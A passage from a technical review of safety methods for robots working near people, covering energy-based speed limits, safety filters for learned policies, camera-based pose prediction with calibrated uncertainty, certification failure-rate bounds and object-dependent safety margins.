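A robot that must always stop before contact can't hand anything over. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023), a benchmark suite, offered a milder version of the shield, which slows the robot to 5 mm/s before contact instead of stopping it completely. The 2024 framework, SARA shield, replaces this fixed speed with energy limits. Whenever contact is possible, it checks whether the robot could trap the person and slows the robot until the robot link's kinetic energy is below the threshold for that body part and type of contact. Thumm and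 colleagues report that this kept the energy below the injury thresholds and made the robot significantly faster than earlier safety methods.

Energy is a better guide than speed alone because it also depends on mass. The final draft of ISO 10218 includes a mode that counts any contact as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues point out that this mode permits only blunt robot parts and that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at this speed. At 0.25 m/s, an arm with an effective mass of 20 kg at the point of contact has 0.63 J of kinetic energy.

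*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checks a deployed robot against energy thresholds from the SARA framework, which are 0.49 J for the hand, 1.30 to 1.50 J for the arm and 1.60 J for the chest. The robot's peak energy in its slow-down zone was 0.295 J, about 60% of the hand threshold. Contact with the lower body is also unlikely because the robot works at a height of more than 0.9 m. These thresholds apply to blunt contact in which the person can move away. A hand trapped against a fixture would need a separate check with lower limits.

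Braking can also suit a learned policy better than changing its path. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) added a safety filter to diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and generate short sequences of actions. The filter slows the robot along the policy's planned path, so the robot stays in situations similar to those in its training data. It uses reachable sets to check that each motion is safe. In simulation and on three real tasks with people, it preserved task success and outperformed reactive methods such as control barrier functions by up to 68%.

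ATACOM also changes the path, so it could cause a similar loss when an engineer adds it to a finished policy. Tölle and colleagues found no such loss in average success with π₀, but their obstacles did not move. A policy trained with ATACOM from the start has the advantage of learning with these changes in place.

### Replacing motion capture with cameras

The reachability shields described so far assume a fixed maximum speed for the person, which makes them very cautious. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) obtain the person's pose from a stereo camera and replace the fixed speed with a network's prediction of where the person could be. A written rule then determines whether the robot can stop in time, which brings the method closer to ATACOM's combination of learned and written constraints.

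The network predicts the future position of each joint of the body and an uncertainty matrix C. The shield then keeps the robot out of a ball around each predicted position, with radius

r = α√λ_max(C)

Here λ_max(C) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, so its square root is the uncertainty in the direction where it is largest. Conformal prediction, described earlier, sets α from errors on held-out data. With α = 5, an uncertainty of 2 cm gives a radius of 10 cm. If another body part hides the joint and the uncertainty rises to 6 cm, the radius grows to 30 cm.

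These predicted regions were 7.6 times smaller in volume than those based on the speed limit in ISO 13855. If the regions are balls, their radius is about half as long, so the robot can work considerably closer to the person before it has to stop.

A second check looks for camera images and movements unlike the training data, for which the calculated margins may be wrong. When it finds one, the software briefly keeps using its previous prediction instead of stopping the robot immediately. In the real-world test, this reduced interruptions by 24%.

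Industrial certification requires an estimate of the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Collaborative robots commonly need performance level d, which means a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence by operation alone would take about three million failure-free hours, or more than 340 years. Thumm and colleagues instead estimate the rate from their motion data and the calibrated predictions, and obtain an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99.999% confidence.

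This bound assumes the person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound for a person who stays the whole hour would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, well outside the range for level d. The cup delivery, where robot and person share a table, is closer to the full-hour case. The method also assumes a single person who is present throughout, and its statistical guarantee applies only to movements like those in the calibration data. Thumm and colleagues describe the result as necessary but not sufficient for level d, because certification covers more than the prediction.

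### Constraints that depend on what is in the scene

A distance field gives the same value whether the robot is holding a sponge or a kettle. A learned model that recognises objects or interprets instructions could select a safety margin from values written by an engineer, for instance 0.10 m for a sponge and 0.30 m for a kettle.

The methods discussed earlier use parts of this approach, but their tests provide little evidence about how it works near people. The image scores Tayal and Nambi use don't distinguish a person from a chair, and Tölle and colleagues used objects on a table as the obstacles in their tests.

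Near people, a wrong label could be as dangerous as a wrong distance. If the model mistakes the kettle for a sponge, the margin shrinks by 20 cm. The engineer can limit this risk by letting the model only increase the margin:

δ = max(δ_min, δ_scene)

Here δ_min is the hand-specified minimum distance for any object, and δ_scene is the distance the model selects. A wrong label can then remove the extra clearance for a kettle, but not the minimum distance that protects the person from the arm.
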